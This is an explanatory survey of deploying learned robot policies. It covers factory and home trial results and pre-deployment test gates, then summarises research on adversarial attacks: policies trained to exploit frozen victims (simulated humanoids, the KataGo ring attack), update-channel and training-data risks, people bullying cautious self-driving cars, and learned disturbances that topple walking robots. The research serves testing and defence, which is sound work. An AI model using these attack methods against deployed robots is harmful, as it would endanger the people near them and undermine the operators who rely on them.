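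BMW's pilot with Figure's robots in South Carolina lasted ten months. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours. That averages about one part every 50 seconds, but the source does not give the number of failures.

The British robot maker Humanoid and Siemens tested a wheeled humanoid at Siemens' electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot's developers trained its actions in simulation with reinforcement learning. The robot moved 60 containers an hour for more than eight hours, with a success rate above 90 percent, the business news site Verdict reports. If the 60 moves include failed attempts, a success rate just above 90 percent would mean almost six failures an hour.

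City News Service reports that humanoids at the Chinese bearing maker ZhaoFeng load parts into machines with a success rate above 98 percent. Each part takes them 35 to 40 seconds, against about 15 for a skilled worker. When the robots arrived, they could not hold the parts steadily and needed about 15,000 rounds of grasping practice. In a year they produced over 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours. The 1,000 hours must be the total for all the robots, since each would then have produced about one part per minute of work. A dozen robots would then have worked about 83 hours each, or roughly ten shifts in a year.

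At 40 seconds per cycle, a robot runs 720 cycles in an eight-hour shift. With a 98 percent success rate, it would fail about 14 times, or once every 33 minutes. If failures are independent, the chance of a shift without any is 0.98⁷²⁰, or about one in two million. In reality, a patch of oil or a change in the light may cause several failures together, so some shifts would have fewer failures and others many more. To average one failure per shift, the robot would need a success rate of 99.86 percent.

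The longer a failure takes to fix, the more production is lost. Suppose a worker needs five minutes to fix each failure and the robot stands idle meanwhile. The average cycle then lasts 46 seconds instead of 40, and a shift yields about 614 good parts instead of 706. A person loading a part every 15 seconds would finish 1,920. ZhaoFeng has adapted 15 robots to its workstations, and at this rate that many robots would keep about two people busy full time with recoveries. If the robot could put the part back and try again, each failure would waste only one cycle.

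### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Homes are harder because nobody can arrange them around the robot. In September 2026 Figure published a test of its Helix 2.5 model in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where it had collected no data. The robots tidied toys, folded towels and made beds, using objects that were not in the task training data. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure fixed the scoring in advance, used one unchanged version of the policy for each task, gave no credit for partial success, and counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

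The robots completed 56 percent of attempts. A comparison policy with the same design and task data, but without earlier training on Figure's large collection of human behaviour, completed 9 percent. The difference measures the value of that earlier training and does not compare Helix 2.5 with Figure's previous product. *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, by Леви, reports 237 successes in 420 attempts, and 8.3 percent for the comparison policy. Figure was testing its own robot, but the rules are much clearer than those behind the factory figures.

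The gap between 56 percent and ZhaoFeng's 98 percent does not show that the home robot is far less skilled, because one household task can require many correct actions. Tidying the living room meant putting away 13 to 15 toys. If that task succeeded at the overall rate of 56 percent, and each of 14 toys was equally difficult, the robot handled each toy correctly about 96 percent of the time. At 98 percent per toy, a robot would clear the whole room only 75 percent of the time. The success rate for the whole room is still the one that matters to the owner.

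### A packaging job that fell short

Siemens also published a less successful attempt in Erlangen, which Zhu and colleagues describe. Two robot arms had to take a transparent bag from a pile, put it into a partly filled cardboard box and press down the box's contents so that it would close. The bag held a manual and a cable. The team further trained π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, on demonstrations.

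After preparing in a laboratory, the team had about two weeks in the factory. The first 693 demonstrations there used fewer bags, placed so that the arms could grasp them easily. Another 199 included bags that the robot first had to move, and 1,401 reproduced the full disorder of production. The policy had to succeed at least 70 percent of the time before each increase in difficulty. This works like raising the difficulty in simulation, except that every example took an operator's time. The team also added 242 demonstrations of recovering from mistakes, bringing the dataset to 2,535 episodes, or about ten hours.

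The final success rate "did not meet expectations", but Zhu and colleagues do not give it. Their error percentages for the two hardest trials, of 30 bags each, fit either 13 or 26 failures per trial, so the success rate would be 57 percent at best. In 65 percent of the failures, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product. In 23 percent, the robot picked up several bags at once, probably because the edges of transparent bags are hard to see.

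Some of the causes lay outside the network's training. The cameras often had a poor view of the bag. The model also had no memory, so the team had to drop a useful human trick, shaking the bag until its contents settle. The other Siemens trial, in the same city, used rigid containers and had a reported success rate above 90 percent. The type of object probably explains much of the difference in success, though the robots and the training differed too.

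### Continuous runs and pre-deployment gates

A usual laboratory test lets the robot try once, after which a person puts everything back in place. At work, each cycle starts wherever the last one ended, and small errors can add up. Tommoro Robotics (2026), in *Habilis-β*, reports that policies with high success in single attempts can deteriorate quickly when they repeat a task. The company therefore runs the robot continuously, usually for an hour, and calculates two numbers:

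tasks per hour = successful tasks ÷ hours of running

mean time between interventions = running time ÷ number of times a person had to help

Any cycle that exceeds its time limit counts as an intervention. In a logistics task with a real humanoid, the company's own model completed 124 tasks an hour and ran for 137 seconds between interventions, or about 26 interventions an hour. The comparison model, π0.5, completed 19 tasks an hour and ran for 46 seconds between interventions. The robot in the shift calculation would be slower, at 88 tasks an hour, but would run for 33 minutes between interventions if every failure needed a person.

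One hour is still too short to reliably distinguish a robot that needs help once a day from one that needs help once a month, because both will probably get through it without any intervention.

A pre-deployment gate is a set of pass marks that a policy must reach before it is deployed. Kim proposes five for picking and placing, all measured in simulation. The policy must grasp successfully at least 92 percent of the time, drop no more than 3 percent of objects and cause no collisions. Its cycle time and its rate of missed grasps must also stay close to those of a reference controller. A policy has to pass all five, so speed cannot make up for collisions. But a 92 percent success rate would allow 58 failed grasps in a 720-cycle shift, and a policy with no collisions in Kim's 68 test scenarios could still collide in about 4 percent of cycles. Both the pass marks and the number of trials therefore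 need to fit the job.

The choice of simulator may matter even more. Kim trained GR00T N1.6, an Nvidia model, on examples from a standard benchmark, and it then succeeded on that benchmark 97.65 percent of the time. The same model failed all 68 of the industrial scenarios, which ran in another simulator, while a hand-written controller passed them all. Six other models also scored zero. Because every learned model failed, they may well share a cause in the test set-up, such as camera images unlike any they had trained on. The result is a good reason to distrust a single benchmark, but neither simulator shows how the model would perform on a physical robot.

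Tests at a gate can also be designed to find failures more efficiently. Kim first ran 20,000 simulated trials spread evenly over the possible conditions, then 10,000 more under conditions where the robot had succeeded 30 to 70 percent of the time. This maps the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, such as heavy objects with slippery surfaces. The trials do not include an opponent who reacts to the robot. Gate testing ends when the robot starts work, so detecting failures during operation requires separate software.

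### What deployment changes for an attacker

Developers normally freeze a policy after validating it, so a weakness that someone finds in it remains until the next update. RECAP does not change this, because the robot learns only when developers retrain it.

Many robots run the same policy, so someone who finds a weakness by practising on one robot in private can try it on all the others. Buying a robot to practise on is not very expensive. Salvador notes that 1X, a competitor of Figure, advertises its NEO home robot for $20,000. An attack that works on one robot may work less well on another, or fail, because of differences in calibration, wear and camera position. Using the same policy on every robot also helps the maker, because a fault reported by one customer can lead to a repair for everyone.

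Who can get near a robot depends on where it works. BMW added barriers and partitions for its pilot, and Amazon's Vulcan picking robot works in a zone without people, according to Rivière and Denain. Anyone in the shopping mall could walk up to the juice robot. In a home, visitors and children can move objects, speak to the robot or show it pictures, and no guard checks what they bring.

Remote updates let developers fix known weaknesses sooner. Figure already updates its deployed robots over the air, according to Sacra's *Figure's Helix Threatens Model Layer*. An attacker who took control of an update channel could change every connected robot at once. Even a legitimate update produces a new policy, so the old test results no longer strictly hold and the developer has to repeat the tests. If the developer trains the new policy on recordings from customers' robots, people who can influence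 the recordings also gain some influence over what the policy learns.

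## Other agents, trained or human, that make a policy fail

An adversarial policy is trained by reinforcement learning against a robot's frozen policy, to make that particular policy fail by acting in the same surroundings. People can also find a robot's weak points by trial and error, and some have discovered that a cautious robot will always give way.

### Why a frozen victim is easier to attack

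Researchers model two agents in a shared space as a two-player Markov game. It works like a single robot's Markov decision process, except that the next state depends on both players' actions and each player has its own reward. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses.

If both players keep learning, each faces an opponent that keeps changing, and a move that worked yesterday may fail today. Freezing the victim removes this difficulty. In any state s, the victim now chooses each possible action v with a fixed probability π(v | s), so the attacker can treat the victim as part of the surroundings, like gravity or a moving floor. The probability that the attacker's action a leads to a new state s′ is

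P(s′ | s, a) = sum over all v of π(v | s) × T(s′ | s, a, v)

where T gives the transition probabilities of the two-player game. As Gleave and colleagues point out, this leaves an ordinary decision process with one player. The attacker doesn't need to know π or T. It acts, observes what happens and collects reward, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm does the rest.

If a frozen opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, a player who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. An opponent that was still learning would switch to scissors, but a frozen one keeps losing. Only a policy that plays all three moves equally often gives an attacker nothing to exploit. Two such policies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own policy.

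Developers of competitive policies often try to get close to an equilibrium through self-play, in which a policy trains against current or older copies of itself. Idealised versions of self-play reach an equilibrium. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) note in *SUB-PLAY* that a finite amount of training does not guarantee one, so a policy trained by self-play may still have weaknesses that training against its own copies did not expose.

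### Humanoids that lost to an opponent on the ground

Gleave and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in simulated humanoids. Other researchers had trained the victim policies by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps and then released them. In the game with the clearest result, a runner has to reach a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. Each humanoid receives the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints, plus the positions of its opponent's joints.

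The attacker played the blocker, and the victim played the runner. The attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as many as the victims, and received a reward only at the end of each game. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

The attacker won 86 percent of its games against this runner, compared with 47 percent for an ordinary blocker. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

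To find out why, the researchers blinded the runner to its opponent by replacing the numbers for the blocker's joints with constant values from a typical starting position. They changed nothing else. The blinded runner beat the attacker in 99 percent of games, but it did worse against the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47 to 78 percent. The attacker had therefore been winning through the effect of its posture on the inputs to the runner's network. Designers face a trade-off, because information about other agents improves normal performance but also gives those agents a way to interfere.

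The attacker lying on the floor must have found particular postures that the runner's network handled badly, because unfamiliar behavior alone was not enough to confuse the runner. The researchers tested this with one opponent that moved at random and another that exerted no force. Both won less than 1 percent of games against the runner and did equally badly in a sumo game. In a third game, a penalty shoot-out, the random and motionless opponents won as many as 30 to 50 percent of games, so some of the attacker's success in that game probably came from victims that were fragile anyway.

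In sumo, a player that falls loses, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring rather than lie down. One victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it, but the attacker won only 62 and 45 percent of games against two others, fewer than ordinary opponents did. The attacker did much worse when both players had four-legged bodies. The researchers suspect that the number of inputs matters, because 24 numbers describe a humanoid opponent's joints and only 15 describe a four-legged one's. But four-legged bodies are also harder to topple, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

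Training the runner further against the attacker, the obvious repair, cut the attacker's win rate from 87 percent to about 10, but the runner lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. Mixing both opponents in training largely prevented this. New attackers trained against the repaired runners won at least as often as the first one had, now by lying where the runner would trip over them. The repair had apparently stopped the purely visual attack and forced the attacker to make contact, which in the physical world is riskier for the attacker and easier to notice.

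### Go as a test of defence

The humanoids were mediocre athletes, so better policies might not have this problem. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Each position it examines counts as a "visit", and at 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than any human.

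The attackers could feed any position to the network of the Go program KataGo and read the output, but could not see its weights. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search. Training it took 0.13 percent as much computing as training KataGo. A hand-written rule about when to pass completely stopped this attacker.

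The researchers then trained a second attacker against the patched program. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. This attacker was trained with 14 percent as much compute as KataGo and won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the original program at 4,096 visits. For most of each lost game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, often until one move before the capture. Yet the attacker lost to human amateurs.

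More search helped, but it was impractically slow. With ten million visits per move, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games and took more than an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware. A walking policy that runs fifty times a second has 20 milliseconds to compute each action.

People could use the attacker's strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose.

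KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the ring attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that directly relates every point on the board to every other. KataGo's network instead combines information from small neighbourhoods step by step, which its developer had suggested might be why it misjudged large rings.

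A different newly trained attacker produced each of these results:

| Defence | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Example positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Example positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Example positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
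| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits, so every version in the table was playing far above human level. The two attackers tested at 512 visits took 6 percent and under 5 percent as much computing to train as their victims. Most of the attackers won with some variation on the ring. The variations look much alike to a person, and the correct reply is about equally easy in all of them, but the networks had not learned the general idea.

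The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 percent of games against the nine-round version won only 4 percent once that version searched 4,096 positions. Each repaired version also beat the attackers it had already faced. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect against all of them. Finding the attacks is the difficult part, and in the nine-round experiment it took 18 times as much computing as the repairs.

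### What a board game says about robots

Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should be easy to defend. The program is far better than its opponents, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the aim of the game is to beat someone who wants to win. A robot has none of these advantages. It is often clumsier than the people around it, those people can do almost anything, and most of its training is on a task without an opponent. By this argument, failure to defend a Go program suggests that robots will be even harder to defend.

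But attackers in Go also have advantages that someone attacking a robot on a street would lack. They had an exact copy of the victim, every move had the intended effect, and losing a game had no consequences. Even so, the ring attack took 2,223 days of GPU time to find. Someone practising on a physical robot has to pick it up whenever it falls. At fifty steps a second, the 20 million steps that Gleave and colleagues needed for a much simpler attack would take 111 hours of uninterrupted contact with the robot.

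A delivery robot also has a different aim from KataGo, which has to win. If the robot stops when something strange happens, it fails at its task but hurts no one. Go has no equivalent of this emergency stop. Weaknesses that would lose a game are therefore acceptable in a robot that can stop safely, as long as it recognises the situation in time. It may not, because a network can be wrongly confident, as KataGo was, and may misjudge how well things are going in just the situations where it matters.

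The results from Go are most useful as evidence about developers' habits. They show that high average skill does not guarantee security, and that withstanding last year's attack is weak evidence that a policy will withstand next year's. They do not show how often an attack would succeed against a robot at work.

### Attackers with less information

Ma and colleagues took away the attacker's advantage of seeing the whole game. In two simulated chasing games, obstacles, distance or closed-off areas sometimes hid the victims from the attackers. This makes learning unstable, because the best move with two victims in sight may be useless with none. The researchers therefore trained a separate policy for each number of visible victims, so two victims required three policies. Some situations came up too rarely to provide enough practice, so for these the attacker also learned from experience in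 neighbouring situations. The method beat the standard attack under all three kinds of restriction.

The victims could still observe everything, which is unrealistic. Retraining them against the attackers was not an adequate defence, but fine-tuning them or switching between several different policies reduced the damage moderately. Ma and colleagues suggest that operators could regularly update their policies and use more varied ones, so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. Operators could do this with robots that receive remote updates.

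An attacker may not need to take part in the victim's task. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders that belonged to neither side in the video game StarCraft II, and other cars in a simple driving simulator. The bystanders did not know the victims' reward, so the researchers rewarded them for damaging the victims and delaying their task. Another network estimated that reward from the part of the scene the bystander could see. The attack reduced the victims' success by 80 percent on a simulated motorway and 40 percent at an intersection. Part of what the attacking cars learned may simply be to get in the way, which would work against a human driver too.

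### From simulation to physical machines

Physical experiments are much rarer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) describe the one in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* as the first test of an adversarial policy in the real world. Ten small wheeled robots, scattered around an indoor arena, had learned to gather in one place. One of the ten was the attacker, whose goal was to keep the group apart.

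It first had to learn which of its movements influenced the others. A common measure of influence is the mutual information between the attacker's action and a victim's next action:

mutual information = uncertainty about the victim's action − uncertainty that remains once the attacker's action is known

An attacker can increase this without changing what the victims do, by adapting to the actions they are about to take. Its own action then predicts theirs very well, and the second term shrinks. Li and colleagues therefore dropped the second term. They also trained another network to choose, for each victim, an action that would harm the group as a whole, and gave the attacker extra reward when the victims became more likely to take those actions.

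The attacker trained in simulation with full information, but in the arena it had to rely on its own observations. Over ten runs per method, it did significantly better than four earlier kinds of attack. In those earlier attacks, the attacker drove off alone while the others gathered, but with the new method one robot followed it away from the group. The effect on real robots was small, since the other eight still met.

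Cost is one reason for the lack of such experiments. Fast robots that compete with each other have tended to need industrial equipment and someone to reset the scene. *KlaskTron* (Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheaper alternative, a robotic version of a tabletop game in which two players push a ball with magnetically guided pegs. Its parts cost under $2,500, and it resets itself after each goal. Its simulator runs 20 million steps in about twelve minutes. As with ANYmal, policies worked on the real table only after training with a motor model learned from recordings. So far the players have trained against their own earlier versions. Nobody has yet frozen one player's policy and trained the other to exploit it, though the platform would make this practical.

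An opponent can also make a policy fail by exploiting weaknesses in the robot's body. In *HARL-A* (Peterson, Allred and colleagues, 2025), simulated ANYmal robots wrestled with low wheeled rovers in a ring. The rovers learned to attack the ANYmals' legs, and the ANYmals learned to drag the rovers out with their limbs, though the reward did not specify either tactic. Preventing the policy from observing its opponent would not help a robot that loses this way, because the robot has not misread the opponent. The remedy may have to be a mechanical change or training against pushes and blows.

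Training against opponents can also make a policy more robust. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), drones trained by racing each other crashed less often in real flight than drones trained to follow a track. They also coped well with opponents they had not trained against. One of those opponents flew poorly outside the simulator but still caused trouble for the race-trained drones, because its behaviour was unlike anything in their training. *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a four-legged robot's navigation policy against a moving obstacle that tries to get in its way, and strengthens the obstacle step by step.

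### Learned policies against skilled people

People adapt faster than any policy in these experiments, and sport gives them a reason to look for weaknesses. D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, had a robot arm play 29 matches against people it had not played before. It won 13, including all its matches against beginners and none against the most advanced players. The robot had 17 separately trained skills, such as a forehand with topspin, and kept updating its estimate of which ones worked against the current opponent. The skills stayed frozen, so choosing better among them could not help much against a shot that none of them handled well. Opponents discovered that the robot returned underspin badly and exploited this.

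Sony's robot, Ace, has since reached professional level. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports wins against seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026, including Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the women's world rankings. The company retrained Ace on shots from earlier matches, so that it could learn from weaknesses its opponents had found. It also made Ace harder to predict by having it vary its shots during a match among nine combinations of direction (left, middle or right) and three kinds of spin.

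All the professionals were new to Ace, whereas the attackers in simulation had millions of attempts. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, said that she could not read the robot's intentions as she could a person's. Only Shiomi appears twice in the results. Ace won 75 percent of the time on her first visit and 100 percent on her second, three weeks later. One rematch is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that a good player can quickly learn to beat the robot. A professional who could train against a frozen copy for months would be a much harder test.

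Learned policies have also flown against human pilots. In August 2020, a policy from the American company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulated dogfight run by DARPA. The policy had perfect information about its opponent's position and relied on head-on gun attacks that training rules forbid human pilots to practise. In September 2023, learned policies flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that experimental software can control, against a crewed F-16 over California. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles an hour. DARPA did not announce who won.

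Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to switch off the learned policy, though DARPA says they never had to do so during the dogfights. The policies had to follow the same safety rules as human pilots in training, and the engagements began with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to attack. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, so the human opponent had no chance to rehearse against a fixed version of the policies. The flights are good evidence that a learned policy can manoeuvre safely near a skilled opponent under supervision, but they were not designed to test what a determined attacker could make it do.

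### People who exploit a robot's caution

Taking advantage of a policy requires much less skill on the road. A self-driving car must avoid collisions, so a driver who pushes ahead can expect it to brake. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people would exploit this. Participants played 20 rounds of an online game in which their car and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer had right of way. Each round paid 13 cents, minus one cent for every two seconds the participant took to cross.

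For 18 participants, the self-driving car always backed off to avoid a collision. Sixteen of them forced it to give way when it had the right of way, and all 16 did so again. Only 32 percent of this group described their own driving as fair, so most people who exploited the car knew they were driving unfairly.

For another 37 participants, the car responded in the next round. After being cut off, it drove onto the bridge and blocked the way for 18 seconds, sounding its horn. The researchers calculated this response as a "Stackelberg punishment", which solves the following problem:

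choose the car's policy that maximises the car's own payoff, provided the driver can earn no more than θ

Here θ was 2 cents, and the driver was assumed to choose the best response to whatever the car did. Without the limit, the car's best policy would have been to bully the driver every time. The harshest punishment would have been to block the bridge forever. With the limit, the car's policy fell between these two, and the car returned to normal as soon as the driver behaved.

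Of the 31 people in this group who cut the car off, 14 never did it again, compared with none of the 16 in the other group. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0016). Some of the effect may have come from the horn, which Cooper and colleagues did not test separately.

Punishment looks less promising on real roads. In the simplified game, crossing first paid about 12 cents and waiting paid about 10, so bullying gained the driver two cents, while being punished cost between eight and ten. A rational driver would stop bullying only if punishment followed at least a fifth to a quarter of the time. In the experiment it always followed, because the same two cars met again a moment later. In a city, a driver may never meet the same robotaxi again, so the company would have to recognise number plates and share them across its fleet. Blocking a real road would also punish everyone waiting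 behind.

A simpler remedy is to make the car yield slightly less predictably, within the limits of safety. Drivers who push in then take a risk, as they do with human drivers, because they cannot be sure the car will stop. But even when the car does not give way at first, it must still brake if the other driver doesn't, and regular commuters might work that out.

### Vandalism, curiosity and protest

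Other people damage robots without gaining anything from it. Kiwibot's pavement delivery robots were vandalised roughly 1,600 times in 80,000 deliveries, or once every 50 deliveries. At that rate, a robot making ten deliveries a day would be vandalised once every five days on average. Operators face this problem far more often than any trained adversary. The total does not separate kicks from attempts to steal the food, so it is of little use in choosing the most effective countermeasure.

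Research on motives has concentrated on children. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had hit, kicked or otherwise seriously mistreated a robot in a Japanese shopping mall. Most said they did it because they were curious how the robot would react or because they enjoyed it, and about half believed that the robot could perceive what they were doing. Such children are more like testers than opponents. An interesting reaction may encourage another kick, so the honking car from the bridge game would be the wrong model for the robot.

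Pranks by adults can look more like attacks. In 2025, about 50 people in San Francisco ordered Waymo robotaxis to the same dead-end street at the same moment, according to the organiser, who compared it to flooding a website with requests. Each request was legitimate on its own. The group exploited how the service dispatches cars, so no improvement in the driving policy would have prevented the prank.

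Protesters may exploit a policy's caution for a political purpose. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars with traffic cones because they objected to the companies' use of public streets. They wanted people to see the stranded cars, so a quick recovery by the operator would have defeated much of the purpose. The motive is less clear for the Waymo cars that people set on fire in Los Angeles in June 2025, during protests against immigration raids. Waymo suspended its service in the area but said it did not believe that anyone had singled out its cars.

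These differences affect what an operator can usefully do. The threat of a slower crossing may deter a driver in a hurry, but not someone who wants to burn a car. The practical defence against fires is to keep vehicles away from the area. To protect a robot from children in a shopping mall, Dražen Brščić and colleagues had it estimate when a group was likely to start mistreating it and move towards nearby adults before the mistreatment began.

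## Small disturbances that make walking robots fall, and training against them

Developers test walking robots against the kicks and shoves they expect. But a robot that withstands a hard kick may still fall after a series of much weaker disturbances, if each comes at the wrong moment. A child kicking a robot in a shopping mall is unlikely to produce such a series, but a neural network trained to search for one can often find it.

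### Standard push tests

For decades, roboticists tested robots' balance by pushing them by hand, kicking them, dragging them with ropes, or hitting them with sticks or swinging balls. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, point out that such tests are hard to standardise. They instead used a pneumatic impactor, which can repeat the same blow, to hit the humanoid robot Digit from the front while it walked on the spot.

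In June 2023, the standards organisation ASTM began work on a common method for testing how well legged robots withstand disturbances, because no standard existed, according to its project page, *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023). The method was still a draft in August 2026, when *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) described a trial of it. In the trial, a 500-gram steel ball swung from a fixed height into a standing Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot. The robot's feet always started in the same place, but its pose varied slightly, so the ball did not always hit the same spot.

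Pushes are easier to repeat in simulation. *RecoverFormer* (2026) pushes a simulated 35-kilogram humanoid, the Unitree G1, from eight directions for 0.1 seconds. The robot recovered every time from forces up to 100 newtons, and more than 68 percent of the time at 250 to 300 newtons. *P-BFM* (2026) applies 50 to 200 newtons for 0.2 seconds. Force alone is a poor measure of how hard a test is, because a push changes the body's speed by force × duration ÷ mass. For a 35-kilogram robot, 300 newtons for 0.1 seconds adds about 0.9 metres a second, while 200 newtons for 0.2 seconds adds about 1.1.

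In all these tests, the experimenter fixes the push in advance, and it does not depend on what the robot is doing.

### An adversary that reacts to the robot

Shi and colleagues compared fixed tests with an adversary that reacts. They started with the simple walking policy that receives 48 numbers, on a simulated ANYmal walking forwards at 0.4 metres a second on flat ground. They tried four standard tests:

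- a constant push in a random direction
- a random push that changed every two seconds
- a push at maximum force whose direction changed every two seconds
- a single random impact lasting 0.2 seconds

None of the pushes made the robot fall in 1,000 trials. By the rule of three, the fall rate under such pushes is below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

The learned adversary had the same force limit, 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, or about a fifth of the robot's weight. It chose a new force at every step, and the robot fell every time.

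Shi and colleagues trained the adversary by reinforcement learning with this reward:

adversary's reward per step = −1 while the robot has not failed + bonuses for tilting, shaking and excessive joint torque

The −1 encourages a quick fall, and the bonuses reward the adversary for progress towards a fall even before it has caused one. An adversary trained on this reward alone tends to switch abruptly between its most extreme outputs. Real sensor errors change more gradually, so the researchers also penalised large weights in the adversary's network, which smooths its output.

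People were much worse at making the robot fall. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the same policy. Each had five minutes with joysticks that pushed the simulated robot and altered its sideways and turning commands. Three made it fall, after 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained another adversary that could not observe the joints and could change its output only five times a second. It made the robot fall in 1.38 seconds, enough time for about seven changes.

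This slower adversary shows that the attack does not depend on inhumanly fast reactions. But the adversary had a whole training run to learn the robot's weaknesses, while the volunteers had five minutes. The experiment shows little about what a patient person could do with a month of practice. It suggests that a developer who tests a robot by shoving it for an afternoon will miss weaknesses that a trained adversary would find.

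### Three degrees of error on a real ANYmal

The simple policy was easy to attack. Shi and colleagues then attacked one of the most robust walking policies available, which Takahiro Miki and others had developed for caves and snowy mountains. This policy rarely fails in the field, and it had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in underground sites. It takes 208 terrain heights as input and keeps a memory of earlier observations.

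The researchers set much tighter limits for this attack. The adversary could command speeds of up to 0.5 metres a second in any horizontal direction and turns of up to 0.5 radians a second. It could falsify the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3 degrees, and push on the feet with up to 15 newtons, about 3 percent of the robot's weight. Each disturbance had to take at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to its maximum.

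On the physical robot, the researchers used only the commands and the orientation errors, because they could not reproduce the simulated forces accurately. With errors of up to 3 degrees, ANYmal lost its balance on flat ground, and they stopped the test before the robot hit the floor. When they scaled the errors down to at most 2 degrees, it stayed up. The results in simulation matched those on the physical robot at both levels.

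Errors of this size occur without an attacker. Shi and colleagues compared the robot's orientation estimate with motion-capture measurements on an ordinary indoor floor and found errors of up to almost 3 degrees. Such errors tend to grow on slippery or uneven ground. The adversary controlled the order and timing of the errors and added commands to match. An attacker standing next to the robot could not produce that sequence without getting false readings and commands into its software.

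Shi and colleagues also tried each kind of disturbance separately in simulation. Commands, orientation errors and forces on the feet did not make the robot fall on their own, but any two of them together did. This is probably because the policy has enough margin to absorb one small problem at a time. For example, a false tilt reading makes the legs correct a lean that does not exist, which does little harm while the body is moving steadily. But if a sudden sideways command has already shifted the body's weight in the same direction, the correction may push it too far. The researchers add that when well-developed controllers fail in the field, there are often several causes acting together.

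The result depends on the limits. Pushes alone were enough against the simple policy, where they reached 100 newtons and acted on the body.

In simulation, an adversary that received the terrain heights turned the robot towards the edge of a staircase and then tipped it over. On flat ground, it tipped the robot over without turning it first. Shi and colleagues also used commands and orientation errors to make a simulated robot fall under a hand-designed model predictive controller, so this kind of weakness is not limited to neural networks.

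### Why reversing the robot's reward made a poor adversary

When Shi and colleagues gave the adversary the robot's own reward with the sign reversed, which seems a natural choice, the robot did not fall.

An adversary trained to minimize a robot's walking reward can do better by making the robot stagger than by making it fall. The reward mostly measures how well the robot walks, and a fall ends the run, so the reward from then on is zero. Suppose the adversary can make the robot walk so badly that it receives −0.5 per control step. At fifty steps a second, ten more seconds of bad walking gain the adversary 250 points, ignoring discounting, while a fall gains it nothing.

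Training the adversary took 240 iterations with the full reward, 650 without the bonuses for tilting and shaking, and 720 without the torque bonus. All three versions made the robot fall. Without the −1 penalty for each step before failure, the attack did not work at all.

An attacker trained on the negative of the robot's reward can still cause falls when a fall lowers that reward more than bad walking does. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses such an attacker against a simulated four-legged robot and reports more falls than earlier attacks caused. This white-box attacker concentrates its disturbances on the sensor readings that most affect the policy's output.

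### What random disturbances miss

Developers already train policies with randomly varied friction, loads and pushes, but an adversary that stays within the same limits can still make the robot fall. Shi and colleagues trained a policy with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. An adversary with the same maximum force still made it fall, because an adversary's pushes add up, while random pushes largely cancel each other out. The policy did withstand stronger attacks than one trained without random pushes.

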